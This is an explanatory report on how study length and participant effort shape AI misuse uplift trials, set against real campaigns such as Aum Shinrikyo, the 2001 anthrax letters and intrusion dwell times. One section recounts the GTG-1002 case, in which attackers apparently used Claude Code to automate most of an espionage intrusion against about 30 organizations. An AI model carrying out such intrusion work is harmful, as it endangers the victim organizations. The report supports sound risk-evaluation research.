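# Study Duration and Participant Effort in AI Misuse Uplift Trials, Compared with Real Attack Campaigns

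## What an uplift trial measures and where time and effort enter

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers set people the same task, give only some of them the AI system, and compare the two groups' results. Trials of this design have looked at students, programmers and customer-service staff. This report covers trials about misuse, which test whether an AI system would help somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, or break into a company's network. Researchers cannot ask anyone to do either, so they pick harmless tasks that call for similar skills. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, and seven of the 16 studies they discussed dealt in some way with the worst an attacker could do. AI developers and governments increasingly use such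 results when deciding how to release a model.

Uplift is how much an AI system improves people's performance over what they could do with the same resources but without the AI. Because the word suggests that improvement is certain, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which can also be zero or negative. "Uplift" is still the common term, and a trial can find negative uplift.

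### Two groups, one task, eight hours

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with no special training and give each of them eight hours, working alone, to find and fix the faults in a small office network. The researchers randomly assign them to two groups of 100, called arms. The control arm may use the internet, while the AI arm may also use an AI system. The researchers then test every network and find that 40 work in the control arm and 60 in the AI arm.

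The random sorting matters because people differ in talent and stubbornness, and with 100 people in each arm those differences roughly cancel. The AI system then explains the gap between the arms, along with some luck, which the researchers can estimate. But random sorting doesn't make either arm resemble real attackers, and it doesn't address the limit of eight hours of working time, after which the researchers count an unfinished task as a failure or stop watching. That limit is a choice, and cost influences it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes this kind of measurement as "expensive and time-consuming".

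### Success ratio and success difference

Two common measures each reduce the counts to a single figure. The success ratio, also called the risk ratio, is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's. The success difference is the AI arm's rate minus the control arm's, in percentage points. For the office network, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and the difference is 20 points.

Now suppose that another trial, with a much harder task, ends with 2% of the control arm and 4% of the AI arm succeeding. The ratio is 2 and the difference is 2 percentage points. Measured by ratio, the AI system helped more with the hard task, but measured by difference, it helped ten times as much with the easy one. Both calculations are correct. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the AI system would add 20 successes in the hard case and 200 in the easy case, so the difference is more useful to someone worried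 about the number of successful attacks. The ratio can be used to estimate danger only by someone who already has an estimate of the danger without AI to multiply by it.

Proportional and absolute gains also differ when different people attempt the same task. State programmes and similarly resourced groups already have a high level of ability, so an AI system may improve their chances by a small proportion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that even a modest gain could have more absolute significance for these groups, because they can combine it with specialist staff and advanced equipment.

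Trial results may also include a third figure, the odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each arm. It is higher than the success ratio whenever the AI arm does better, and the gap widens as success becomes more common. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a success ratio of around 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

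### Unfinished work

Sixty people in the control arm had no working network after eight hours, and the trial counts them all as failures. Some gave up before lunch, some would never have succeeded, and a few may have been ten minutes from finishing. Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation ends before the outcome is known, either because the trial has stopped or because the participant has left.

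A trial that stops for everyone at once treats both arms alike, but researchers still have to decide how to count people who leave early. They can count every leaver as a failure, which measures how many of the people who started succeeded in the time allowed. Or they can censor leavers, which means treating their results as unknown after the day they left and assuming they would have done about as well as those who stayed. That assumption is generous if people leave because they are stuck. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the main analysis counted dropouts as failures, and the analysis of time to success censored them.

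It matters, too, which arm people leave. If the control participants who find the task hardest drop out and the researchers then ignore them, the remaining control arm is more skilled than the one they started with, and the measured uplift shrinks. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this very example but has the estimate going up, which looks like a slip.)

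A floor effect is a failure to detect a difference because almost nobody in either arm succeeds. If the 200 people are given a task that takes a capable beginner about a hundred hours, and the limit stays at eight, there might be one success in the AI arm and none in the control arm. That result wouldn't show that the AI system is useless, because the trial would have come out much the same if the system were very useful. This happens in real laboratory trials. Hong and colleagues counted 4 successes among 77 people with AI and 5 among 76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the success ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. One remedy is to record milestones, which are partial successes that the researchers define in advance. The opposite problem is the ceiling effect, where nearly everybody succeeds with or without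 help.

### What "a longer study" can mean

Lengthening the trial is the obvious response to a floor effect, but "longer" can mean at least four things, and a trial can be long in one sense and short in another.

It can mean more working hours. When several people share a job, the usual unit is the person-hour, and the total is everyone's hours added together. Five people who work 100 hours each put in 500 person-hours, the same as one person who works 500 hours, but the group can divide the labour, while the person working alone has longer to learn.

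A longer trial can mean more calendar time, which includes waiting. Cell cultures take days to grow, orders take time to arrive, and people solve some problems only after a night's sleep. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. That is 156 working hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, half of what a reader might assume from "eight weeks". Conditions can also change over calendar time. Two AI developers released new models before the trial ended, and participants in the AI arm were able to use them.

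The number of attempts each participant gets is separate from the time limit. If a participant in the office-network trial wrecks the network in the third hour, the researchers can send that person home or provide a fresh copy. The time limit is eight hours under either rule, but the second rule lets people learn from a mistake, so the success rates will differ. Outside the trial, an AI system might also lead people to try more often, or lead more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this effect volume uplift and defines it as the number of attempts times the number of actors with AI, divided by the same product without AI. A trial in which a fixed number of people each make one attempt holds both of those numbers constant, so it cannot measure volume uplift.

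Finally, a study may cover more stages. A campaign is an entire real attack effort, from the decision to act until success, abandonment or capture, and a stage is a part of it that must succeed before a later part can. Most of a campaign's work may lie in stages that a trial leaves out. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and they warn that their results therefore do not show whether the participants could have set up a laboratory on their own. Running the same trial for more weeks would not have shown this either.

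Having people write plans is a cheap way to cover many stages. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports on 527 non-experts who wrote plans and 67 specialists who judged them, and concedes that judgements of what would work are projections. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of uplift trials about paper exercises, and many doubted that such tasks are good substitutes for the real thing. They also described a trade-off between following a path from end to end and studying a few steps closely. With a fixed budget, covering more stages usually means spending less time on each.

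### What "more effort" can mean

"Effort" is similarly ambiguous. Two people can spend the same 156 hours at the same bench but differ in effort per hour, with one concentrating and the other waiting for the session to end. Researchers can observe some of this by logging active and idle time or counting the questions a participant asks the AI system. This is worth measuring because effort per hour may differ between the arms. Having an interesting new tool can make people more motivated. Control participants who know what they are missing may lose heart, which inflates the measured uplift, or may try to prove they can do without it, which shrinks the measured uplift.

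Effort can also mean persistence, which is continuing after a failure. Persistence differs from intensity because a person may work hard for a day, fail, and never come back. A trial can observe persistence only if it lets participants try again and runs long enough that they are seriously tempted to give up.

Some people also spend their own time and money on the task, such as by reading at night, buying a better machine or taking a course. Trials tend to rule this out because nobody can tell what the AI system contributed if much of the work happened elsewhere. Hong and colleagues forbade participants to study the subject outside the sessions and gave them access to the study's devices only during those hours. A real attacker has no such restrictions but also has to get their own equipment.

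An attacker has also chosen the goal. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the people in threat models are often highly motivated and persistent, and they recommend designing pay to motivate participants to a similar level. It is doubtful that money can do this for all three kinds of effort, since a bonus might well make someone concentrate but seems less likely to make them spend their savings.

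### From the trial to the campaign

Decision-makers want to know what happens over a whole campaign, not just in eight hours. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which AI developers say what level of danger would make them act, cites a threshold for "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold covers every stage and sets no time limit. The developer names uplift trials as the way to assess it, but the review criticizes the developer for not saying how much uplift is material. A trial measures uplift for its own participants within its own time limit, while the decision depends on uplift for different kinds of people over an effort that may last far longer. Readers sometimes cannot tell how large this gap is. One practitioner interviewed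 by Paskov and colleagues complained about developers' published reports on their models: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

A short trial can overstate or understate the uplift that an AI system would give over a longer period. If the researchers reran the office-network trial with a limit of three months instead of eight hours, the control arm might catch up, with success rates rising from 40% in the control arm and 60% in the AI arm to 90% and 92%. The AI system would have made people faster, but the eight-hour trial would have greatly overstated its effect on who eventually succeeds. On the task where one person in the AI arm succeeded and nobody in the control arm did, the three-month rates might instead be 5% in the control arm and 25% in the AI arm, in which case the short trial would have missed nearly all of the uplift. The success ratio and the success difference can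 also move in opposite directions. If success rates rose from 2% in the control arm and 4% in the AI arm at eight hours to 40% and 60% at three months, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5 while the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 20. The short trial would then have overstated the uplift as a ratio and understated it as a difference.

Measured uplift could plausibly fall or rise over a longer trial. It could fall as the excitement of a new tool wears off, which a short trial would end too soon to show. It could rise because people need time to learn to use an AI system well. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift for complete beginners, but thought they might succeed with the same system after six months of practice.

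It is also hard to tell whether a trial overstates or understates uplift when its participants try less hard than real attackers would. A person who would keep trying for a year might succeed without the AI system, in which case access would mostly just help them succeed sooner. But the same person might also get more out of the AI system by spending that year asking it questions that a paid participant would not bother to ask. Access to AI may itself affect how long people keep trying. Someone who gets a helpful answer after the fourth failure may make a fifth attempt instead of quitting. Hourly pay keeps participants in both arms working whether or not they are making progress, so a trial that pays by the hour will probably miss much of the uplift that comes from AI access keeping people from giving up.

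## How long real weapons and intrusion campaigns take

An eight-week trial may be long or short, depending on the campaign it represents. A Japanese cult pursued biological and chemical weapons for about five years. The man the US government blames for the 2001 anthrax letters seems to have needed weeks, and some criminal intruders move from one stage of an attack to the next in minutes. So describing the simulated attacker only as "a terrorist group" or "a state hacker" gives designers little basis for choosing a trial's length.

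### Describing a campaign

A usable description covers eight things:

- the calendar time, with the event that counts as the start
- the person-hours, leaving out time spent waiting
- the number of people, including helpers who did not know the purpose
- their skill at the start, and how well it fitted the task
- the money they spent, and anything valuable they had for free, such as an employer's laboratory
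- the number of attempts
- the stages they went through themselves, as opposed to those somebody else had completed for them
- the reason the campaign ended

Most accounts report little beyond calendar time, because dates are the easiest thing to recover afterwards. But calendar time is a poor guide to how much work a campaign took. If a part takes an hour to order and six weeks to arrive, an AI system that halves the ordering time barely shortens the campaign.

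The meaning of a campaign's length depends on why the campaign ended. If the attackers succeeded after two years, two years was enough for them. If police arrested them at that point, the case is censored, meaning nobody knows how long they would have needed. If they gave up, the length reflects their patience more than the difficulty of the task.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio and became a cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied its weapons programmes with the help of key insiders, some on death row. Bleek bases his account in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* on the first edition of that study and worked on the early stages of its research, so the two accounts are not independent. Both also rely on people's memories from more than a decade earlier.

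According to Bleek, Asahara ordered the biological work after the cult's humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections. Members tried to attack several sites in early 1990, within months of the order. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know about the weapons, but after the arrests the cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It resumed biological work in 1992 and made more attempts in 1993, also without casualties. CFR's *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a New York Times investigation that counted at least nine attempted biological attacks, all of which failed.

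The cult's biological work spanned three to four years, from 1990 to 1993, but for between one and two of those years it had no biological programme. There may have been other gaps. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch of the Danzig study, mentions that police activity led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times, even though the police pursuit was "remarkably lax". Danzig told the audience it was "striking that they kept coming back to this".

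Turning this into person-hours takes some guesswork. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks and other crimes, while ordinary members helped to staff the facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for. If between 3 and 12 people worked full time on the biological programme for two years, at 2,000 hours a year, the total would be 12,000 to 48,000 person-hours. This could be too high, because the leaders had many other projects (they prospected for uranium in Australia and bought a military helicopter), or too low, because it leaves out the ordinary members. The low estimate equals the working time of about 77 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, at 156 hours each.

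Aum had money and educated members as well as time, and it spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But Danzig pointed out that a virologist is not a bacteriologist, and the programme worked with bacteria. A trial designer who recruited "people with graduate training in biology" to represent Aum would match the cult's credentials but might still get participants with much more relevant experience.

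The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. The cult was already building production facilities in autumn 1990, when it tore them down. Members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to the CNAS report. Arrests then ended the campaign.

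Aum's work could be counted as one campaign or two. If the goal was a biological weapon, Aum failed after three or four years. If the goal was to kill many people with some unconventional weapon, it succeeded after about four years, and the biological work was a long detour. A trial with one fixed task can only represent the narrower goal, because participants who get stuck can't change the task as real attackers can.

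### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax to two US senators and several media organizations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army laboratory, carried out the attacks alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include an official response, dated February 2011, to the National Academy of Sciences' review of the science behind the investigation. The timings below depend on the Department's conclusion being correct.

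Even with a single suspect and detailed records, the 2001 anthrax letter campaign could be said to have taken three, four or eight weeks. The two mailings were postmarked three weeks apart, on 18 September and 9 October. Investigators treated 11 September as the start of the first period in which somebody could have prepared and sent the letters, which makes it four weeks. But Ivins's evening and weekend hours in the secure laboratory had started rising in mid-August. If that work was part of the plot, the campaign lasted about eight weeks and began before the 11 September attacks, whose date appears on the letters.

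Entry logs also allow an estimate of hours, which is rare. From January to July 2001, Ivins spent under nine hours in that laboratory outside normal working time, a little more than an hour a month. He then spent 11 hours there in August, 31 in September, 16 in October and six in November. From the start of August to the second mailing in October, his time there outside normal working hours came to about 54 hours. This included about seven hours on the three evenings before the first mailing and about 15 hours over eight consecutive nights before the second. Between those two periods, he went more than a week without working in the laboratory in the evening.

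Those 54 hours are an uncertain estimate. The figure may be too high, because Ivins told investigators that he went to the laboratory to get away from a difficult home life, and he recorded some legitimate work on a few of the nights. It may also be too low, since it leaves out the daytime and anything he did elsewhere. The hours were also part of the case against him, so someone who doubts the Department's conclusion has no reason to treat them as time spent preparing the attack.

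If the estimate is roughly right, it is about a third of the time that each novice had in Hong and colleagues' trial. Ivins was an expert who worked every day with the right equipment, and he had created the parent material as part of his job in 1997. His career had already covered most of the stages that a beginner would face, so the comparison doesn't show that the trial was three times as long as it needed to be. A campaign's hours are close to meaningless without the entries for prior skill and stages.

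### Time undetected and time worked

Intrusions into computer networks leave more records than weapons plots, and security companies publish figures on them every year. The best-known is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, reports a worldwide median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired by foreign companies, the figure is 122 days according to Endigest, a service that publishes machine-written summaries of company blogs. Endigest calls this an average, while Mandiant's figure is a median. A few intrusions that stay hidden for years can raise an average a lot but barely change a median.

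Dwell time measures how long an intruder is present, not how much they work, so a dwell time of 122 days doesn't imply that a trial about espionage should last four months. An intruder recorded at 122 days could be a spy who checks in for 20 minutes a week, which adds up to less than six hours of work, or a fraudulent employee who works full time, which adds up to about 700 hours.

Dwell time also leaves out everything before entry, such as choosing a target and preparing tools, so the campaign may be much longer than the dwell time. Because dwell time is measured separately for each victim, a team that breaks into 30 organizations on the same day and stays in each for 14 days accumulates 420 days of dwell time in two weeks.

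A single median dwell time also combines two groups of attackers with different goals, so it doesn't describe either one. Mandiant describes criminals who aim for immediate impact and spies who aim to stay as long as they can. Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal themselves at some point, so a short dwell time may mean that they succeeded quickly. For spies, it usually means that somebody caught them.

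The median can rise even when no attacker has slowed down. Suppose a company investigates five intrusions, which lasted 2, 5, 11, 14 and 120 days, so the median is 11. The next year it investigates five of the same lengths and two more, of 130 and 150 days, and the median rises to 14. Mandiant (2026) similarly attributes most of the 2025 rise to the number of long-hidden intrusions it dealt with that year. The change from 11 to 14 days is therefore not evidence that a typical attack takes three days longer, and it is not a reason to lengthen a trial.

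### Campaigns of hours, and the effect of AI

Some intrusions end so quickly that a long trial would misrepresent them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which one group got into a network and another took over. The second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the initial infection, and went on to destroy the victim's backups and deploy ransomware, software that locks files until the owner pays. More generally, the time between one group gaining access and the next receiving it fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Endigest.

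That is a factor of more than 1,300, but the 22 seconds are only the gap between two stages. The wait at the handover has almost disappeared, though the groups still have to do the work before and after it. Neither figure includes the months or years they may have spent building up their tools and business contacts.

Even so, an eight-hour limit may be quite realistic for the part of such an attack that follows the break-in, and a longer limit could make a trial less realistic. Attackers risk discovery for as long as they are in a real network, whereas participants on a practice network with no defenders can use all the time they are given. Someone who succeeds on the fifth day of such a trial might have lost access on the first day of a real attack. Long trials are easier to justify for work the victim can't see, such as preparing an intrusion or a weapon.

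AI may be making campaigns even shorter, but the evidence is limited. The 22-second handover doesn't show this, because ordinary automation could be just as fast. Mandiant reports that attackers use language models, but it puts more emphasis on the human and organizational failures that let attackers in.

The more direct evidence comes from a case that Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the activity in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work against about 30 organizations, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic announced the campaign two months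 after detecting it, but that is how long the company took to respond, and the detection date doesn't show when the attackers started.

A human share of only 10–20% of the work would mean that AI cut the person-hours to between a tenth and a fifth only if the percentage refers to hours and the attackers would have done all the same work without AI. Neither is obvious. The steps left to people may have been the slow ones, such as deciding what was worth pursuing, and a team without AI might never have gone after 30 organizations. The attackers could have used the time they saved to attack more widely, in which case AI would have made the campaign broader without making it shorter.

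This is one company's account of one campaign, and Anthropic can observe how people use its own models but not other companies' models. Anthropic also writes that cyber capabilities had been doubling every six months in its evaluations. That is a reason to expect faster campaigns, but the evaluations don't measure how long attackers take.

The description of a case like this needs a ninth entry for the hours the AI system worked unattended. Person-hours exclude those hours, and calendar time combines them with waiting. If an operator starts an AI system and returns the next morning, the operator has worked for only a few minutes, but the system may have done a great deal of work overnight.

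### The cases side by side

The table lists the original eight entries for each case. "Est." marks a figure based on the assumptions explained above, and a dash marks an empty entry.

| | Aum, biological | Aum, chemical | Anthrax letters | GTG-1002 | Ransomware case, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 3–4 years, with a gap of 1–2 years (est.) | At least 4 years, with interruptions (est.) | 3–8 weeks, depending on the start (est.) | Detected mid-September 2025; length – | About 70 minutes from infection to the second group's first activity; total – |
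| Person-hours | 12,000–48,000 (est.) | – | About 54 outside normal hours (est.); daytime – | 10–20% of the work left to people; hours – | – |
| People | Core of about 12, plus helpers | Same core, plus helpers | 1 | – | Two groups |
| Prior skill | Virologist and doctor, without the right experience | Scientific training; details – | Expert in this exact work | State-sponsored group; details – | Professional criminals |
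| Money | Millions of dollars, shared with the chemical programme | See biological programme | Employer's laboratory; own spending – | – | – |
| Attempts | At least 9 | 2 mass attacks, plus attempts on individuals | 2 mailings | About 30 targets | 1 victim |
| Stages | All, from acquisition to attack | All, from building a plant to attack | Preparation and mailing; laboratory and starting material already there | Most of an intrusion, largely automated | Entry by one group, the rest by another |
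| Reason for ending | Fear of a raid in 1990; failure in 1993 | Arrests after the subway attack | Unknown; suspect died in 2008 | Anthropic disrupted it | Attackers deployed the ransomware |
| Sources | Bleek; CFR; CNAS | Bleek; CNAS | Department of Justice | Anthropic; SecureWorld | Help Net Security |

The person-hours row has the fewest entries, but it is the one trial designers need most when they set a limit on working time. They will usually have to estimate person-hours, as with Aum, and publishing the estimate with its assumptions would help readers.

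### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread aerosolized biological weapons or anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Two cases are too few for an average, and there are reasons to think these two are not typical.

We know as much as we do about Aum's biological programme largely because its chemical programme killed people. Neighbours of a cult building complained about one of the 1993 attempts, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Even then the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties, and it seems nobody questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme until Danzig's team did. By autumn 1990, Aum had run that programme for less than a year, attempted several attacks and dismantled the evidence. If it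 had given up for good then, quite possibly nobody outside the cult would ever have found out.

Other groups may have considered biological weapons and given up early. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, recommended them in his manifesto, though no evidence has emerged that he obtained any or could make them. People read the manifesto because he had committed mass murder by other means. Someone who looked into the same idea for a weekend and dropped it would have left no trace.

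The detailed account of the anthrax letters also took investigators seven years and over 600,000 working hours, more than ten thousand times the hours that Ivins is supposed to have spent in the laboratory. Investigators don't put that much work into reconstructing plots that hurt no one.

Incomplete records can make campaigns look longer than they usually are. Suppose 20 groups set out to build a weapon. Fifteen give up after a month, four give up after a year, and one continues for four years until the police catch it. The average campaign lasts between five and six months, and the median lasts one month. But only the four-year campaign is on record, so a researcher who relied on the record would conclude that people who want such weapons are extraordinarily persistent.

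This is a serious problem for estimating how many groups would get far if they had AI, but less of a problem for studying the few that do get far, which are the most likely to kill people. The 19 groups that gave up are the ones whose behaviour AI might change most, by getting them past whatever made them stop, and there is no record of how long they tried or what stopped them.

The sample of intrusions is larger, but it may be biased in either direction. Dwell time can be measured only after an intrusion is discovered, so the longest intrusions are missing or enter the figures years late. Many of the shortest are missing too, because a company that blocks an intruder within minutes has little reason to call in Mandiant. Nobody can tell from the published median which gap is larger.

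## How a time limit changes the measured uplift

A short trial can overstate or understate the uplift over a longer period. A success curve, which plots the share of an arm that has succeeded by each point in time, shows why. Both arms start at zero, and researchers compare them at the time limit. The shapes of the two curves determine whether a longer limit raises or lowers the uplift.

The three cases below are invented illustrations, and their numbers are not estimates for any real task or AI system. Each case uses time limits of 10, 160 and 1,000 working hours, which are roughly a long day, a month of full-time work and half a year. The middle limit is close to the 156 hours that Hong and colleagues gave their participants.

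### One step, twice as fast

Suppose a task needs a single breakthrough, and anyone in the control arm who hasn't had it yet has a 0.2% chance of having it in the next hour. After one hour, 99.8% of the arm is still unfinished. After two hours it is 99.8% of 99.8%, and so on. If the chance builds up continuously instead of once an hour, the unfinished share after t hours is e^(−0.002t), where e is about 2.718. Everyone else has succeeded, so the success curve is

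1 − e^(−rt), with r = 0.002 an hour.

The AI system doubles people's speed, so the AI arm has the same curve with r = 0.004. The average time to success is 1/r, which is 500 hours without AI and 250 hours with it.

Dividing the AI arm's curve by the control arm's gives a success ratio of 1 + e^(−0.002t), which is one plus the share of the control arm that has not yet finished. At 10 hours almost no one has finished, and the ratio is 1.98. It falls to 1.73 at 160 hours and 1.14 at 1,000 because the control arm catches up, even though the AI system is as helpful in the last hour as in the first.

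The hazard ratio, which compares the two arms' success rates from moment to moment, is 2 throughout. *Hazard ratio*, an introduction for medical researchers, warns that this figure and the ratio of cumulative results can differ considerably for the same data. Trials that measure time to success often report the hazard ratio, and a reader who took "2" to mean twice as many successes would be about right for a 10-hour limit but badly wrong for a 1,000-hour one.

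The difference in success rate between the AI and control arms is 1.9 percentage points at 10 hours and 19.9 at 160. It peaks at 25 points at about 347 hours, when half the control arm and three quarters of the AI arm have succeeded. By 1,000 hours it has fallen to 11.7 points.

### Three steps in sequence

Now suppose the task has three equally hard steps, and people must finish each step before starting the next. Each step takes 100 hours on average without AI (r = 0.01) and 50 with it (r = 0.02), so the whole task takes an average of 300 hours without AI and 150 with it.

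Write x for rt, the average number of steps a person would complete in t hours if there were always another step to do. The chance of having completed none is e^(−x). The chance of exactly one is x·e^(−x), and of exactly two (x²/2)·e^(−x). Anyone else has finished, so the success curve is

1 − e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2).

When x is small, this is very close to x³/6. The AI system doubles x, which multiplies x³ by eight, so the success ratio approaches 8 at very short limits. It is 7.4 at 10 hours, 2.9 at 160 hours and 1.0 at 1,000 hours. With more steps, the ratio at very short limits would be higher, approaching 16 for four steps and 32 for five.

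The model comes from cancer research. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, wanted to explain why death rates from cancer rose with roughly the sixth power of age, which corresponds to seven stages in this model. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the general result that the early rate is proportional to the product of the rates of the separate stages, which is why the 8 is 2 × 2 × 2.

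The early ratio depends heavily on how many steps the AI system speeds up. If it doubles the speed of only one of three steps, the ratio starts at 2 and falls to 1.4 by 160 hours, compared with 2.9 at that point when it speeds up all three. Real help with one part of a long task can therefore be hard to detect in the final results.

That may be part of what happened in Hong and colleagues' trial. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, one of the people who ran the trial reports that AI showed signs of helping at individual steps, even though the two arms completed all three core tasks at almost the same rate. Participants had to succeed at one of those tasks, cell culture, before they could attempt another, virus production.

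The three-step formula allows a rough check. Five of the 76 people in the control arm succeeded, or 6.6%. If the tasks were three equal steps and AI doubled the speed of each, about 28% of the AI arm should have succeeded, a ratio of a little over 4. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the ratio had an upper limit of 2.62. If AI doubled the speed of only one step, the formula gives about 11% and a ratio of 1.6. That is well within the interval, but so are no effect and a somewhat lower success rate with AI. The real tasks weren't equally hard, and five successes are a weak basis for any calculation, but it looks unlikely that AI doubled everyone's speed on every step.

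*The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a 2026 critique of applying the cancer model to that disease, lists four assumptions of the model: steps happen in a fixed order, they cannot be undone, they are independent of one another, and everyone would finish given unlimited time. Practical work can break all of these assumptions. For example, a contaminated culture sends someone back to the start, and a person who is quick at one step will probably be quick at the next. The assumption that everyone eventually finishes matters most for long campaigns.

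### More people succeed, but slowly

Some people will never finish a task, however long they have, because they lack something that time alone doesn't supply. Suppose that only 10% of the control arm could ever succeed, and that those who can take 25 hours on average. With AI, 40% can succeed, but they take 100 hours on average. The two curves are

0.10(1 − e^(−0.04t)) for the control arm and 0.40(1 − e^(−0.01t)) for the AI arm.

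A short trial would find almost no uplift from a system that eventually quadruples the number of people who succeed. Both arms start with the same success rate, 0.4% of participants per hour (0.10 × 0.04 and 0.40 × 0.01), so the success ratio starts at 1. It rises to 1.15 at 10 hours, 3.2 at 160 and 4.0 at 1,000.

This can happen even if the AI system slows nobody down. The AI arm's curve is the same if the capable 10% finish as fast as before and another 30% take 125 hours on average because they first have to learn a good deal from the AI system. Most successes in a trial's first ten hours would then come from people who didn't need the help.

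### The same cases at three limits

The percentages below come from the formulas, and the ratios and differences come from the unrounded percentages.

| Invented case | Time limit | Control arm | AI arm | Success ratio | Success difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, twice as fast | 10 hours | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.98 | 1.9 points |
| | 160 hours | 27.4% | 47.3% | 1.73 | 19.9 points |
| | 1,000 hours | 86.5% | 98.2% | 1.14 | 11.7 points |
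| Three steps, each twice as fast | 10 hours | 0.015% | 0.115% | 7.4 | 0.1 points |
| | 160 hours | 21.7% | 62.0% | 2.9 | 40.3 points |
| | 1,000 hours | 99.7% | Over 99.9% | 1.0 | 0.3 points |
| More people succeed, but slowly | 10 hours | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.15 | 0.5 points |
| | 160 hours | 10.0% | 31.9% | 3.2 | 21.9 points |
| | 1,000 hours | 10.0% | 40.0% | 4.0 | 30.0 points |

The success difference is tiny at 10 hours in every case. This would be true of almost any task, since both curves start at zero and take time to separate. A small difference in a very short trial is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is safe. The ratio, however, can be anywhere from about 1 to more than 7 at 10 hours.

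A floor effect can also hide the ratio of 7.4. With 100 people in each arm of the three-step trial, there is about an 88% chance that nobody in either arm finishes within 10 hours. Researchers can make up for short hours with more participants, but here they would need about 6,500 people in the control arm to expect a single success. They could instead record a milestone, such as completing the first step. By 10 hours, about 9.5% of the control arm and 18.1% of the AI arm would have completed it, a ratio of 1.9. This difference is much easier to detect, but the ratio is far below the 10-hour ratio for the whole task. Cubing 1.9 gives a closer estimate, about 7, provided the AI system helps as much with the other two steps, which almost nobody has reached, as it does with the first.

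The 160-hour results are the most worrying for decision-makers because the success difference at that point doesn't show whether it will grow or shrink with more time. It is nearly the same in the one-step case and the case where more people succeed slowly, at 19.9 and 21.9 points. By 1,000 hours, the first has fallen to 11.7 points and the second has risen to 30. The three-step difference, the largest of all, has nearly vanished by then.

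### When people differ

The formulas assume that everyone who can succeed is equally quick and that everyone works until the time limit, although real people sometimes give up. Differences in speed can mislead researchers who want to know whether AI is still helping late in a trial.

In another version of the one-step task, the AI system still doubles everyone's speed, but people differ in skill. Half the people in each arm have an unaided success rate of 0.38% an hour and the other half 0.02%, so the average is still 0.2%. After 500 hours, most of the fast people in the AI arm have finished, and nearly everyone still working is slow. More of the fast people in the control arm are still working. As a result, the people still working succeed at about 0.059% an hour in the AI arm and 0.071% in the control arm. A researcher who compared only these people would wrongly conclude that the AI system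 had started to slow people down.

*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* describes this kind of selection in medical trials, where it can make a hazard ratio change over time even if the treatment's effect is constant within every group of patients. The success ratio and success difference don't have this problem because they count everyone who started. But they still depend on the mix of participants, so a designer can't apply values measured in one group to another with a different mix.

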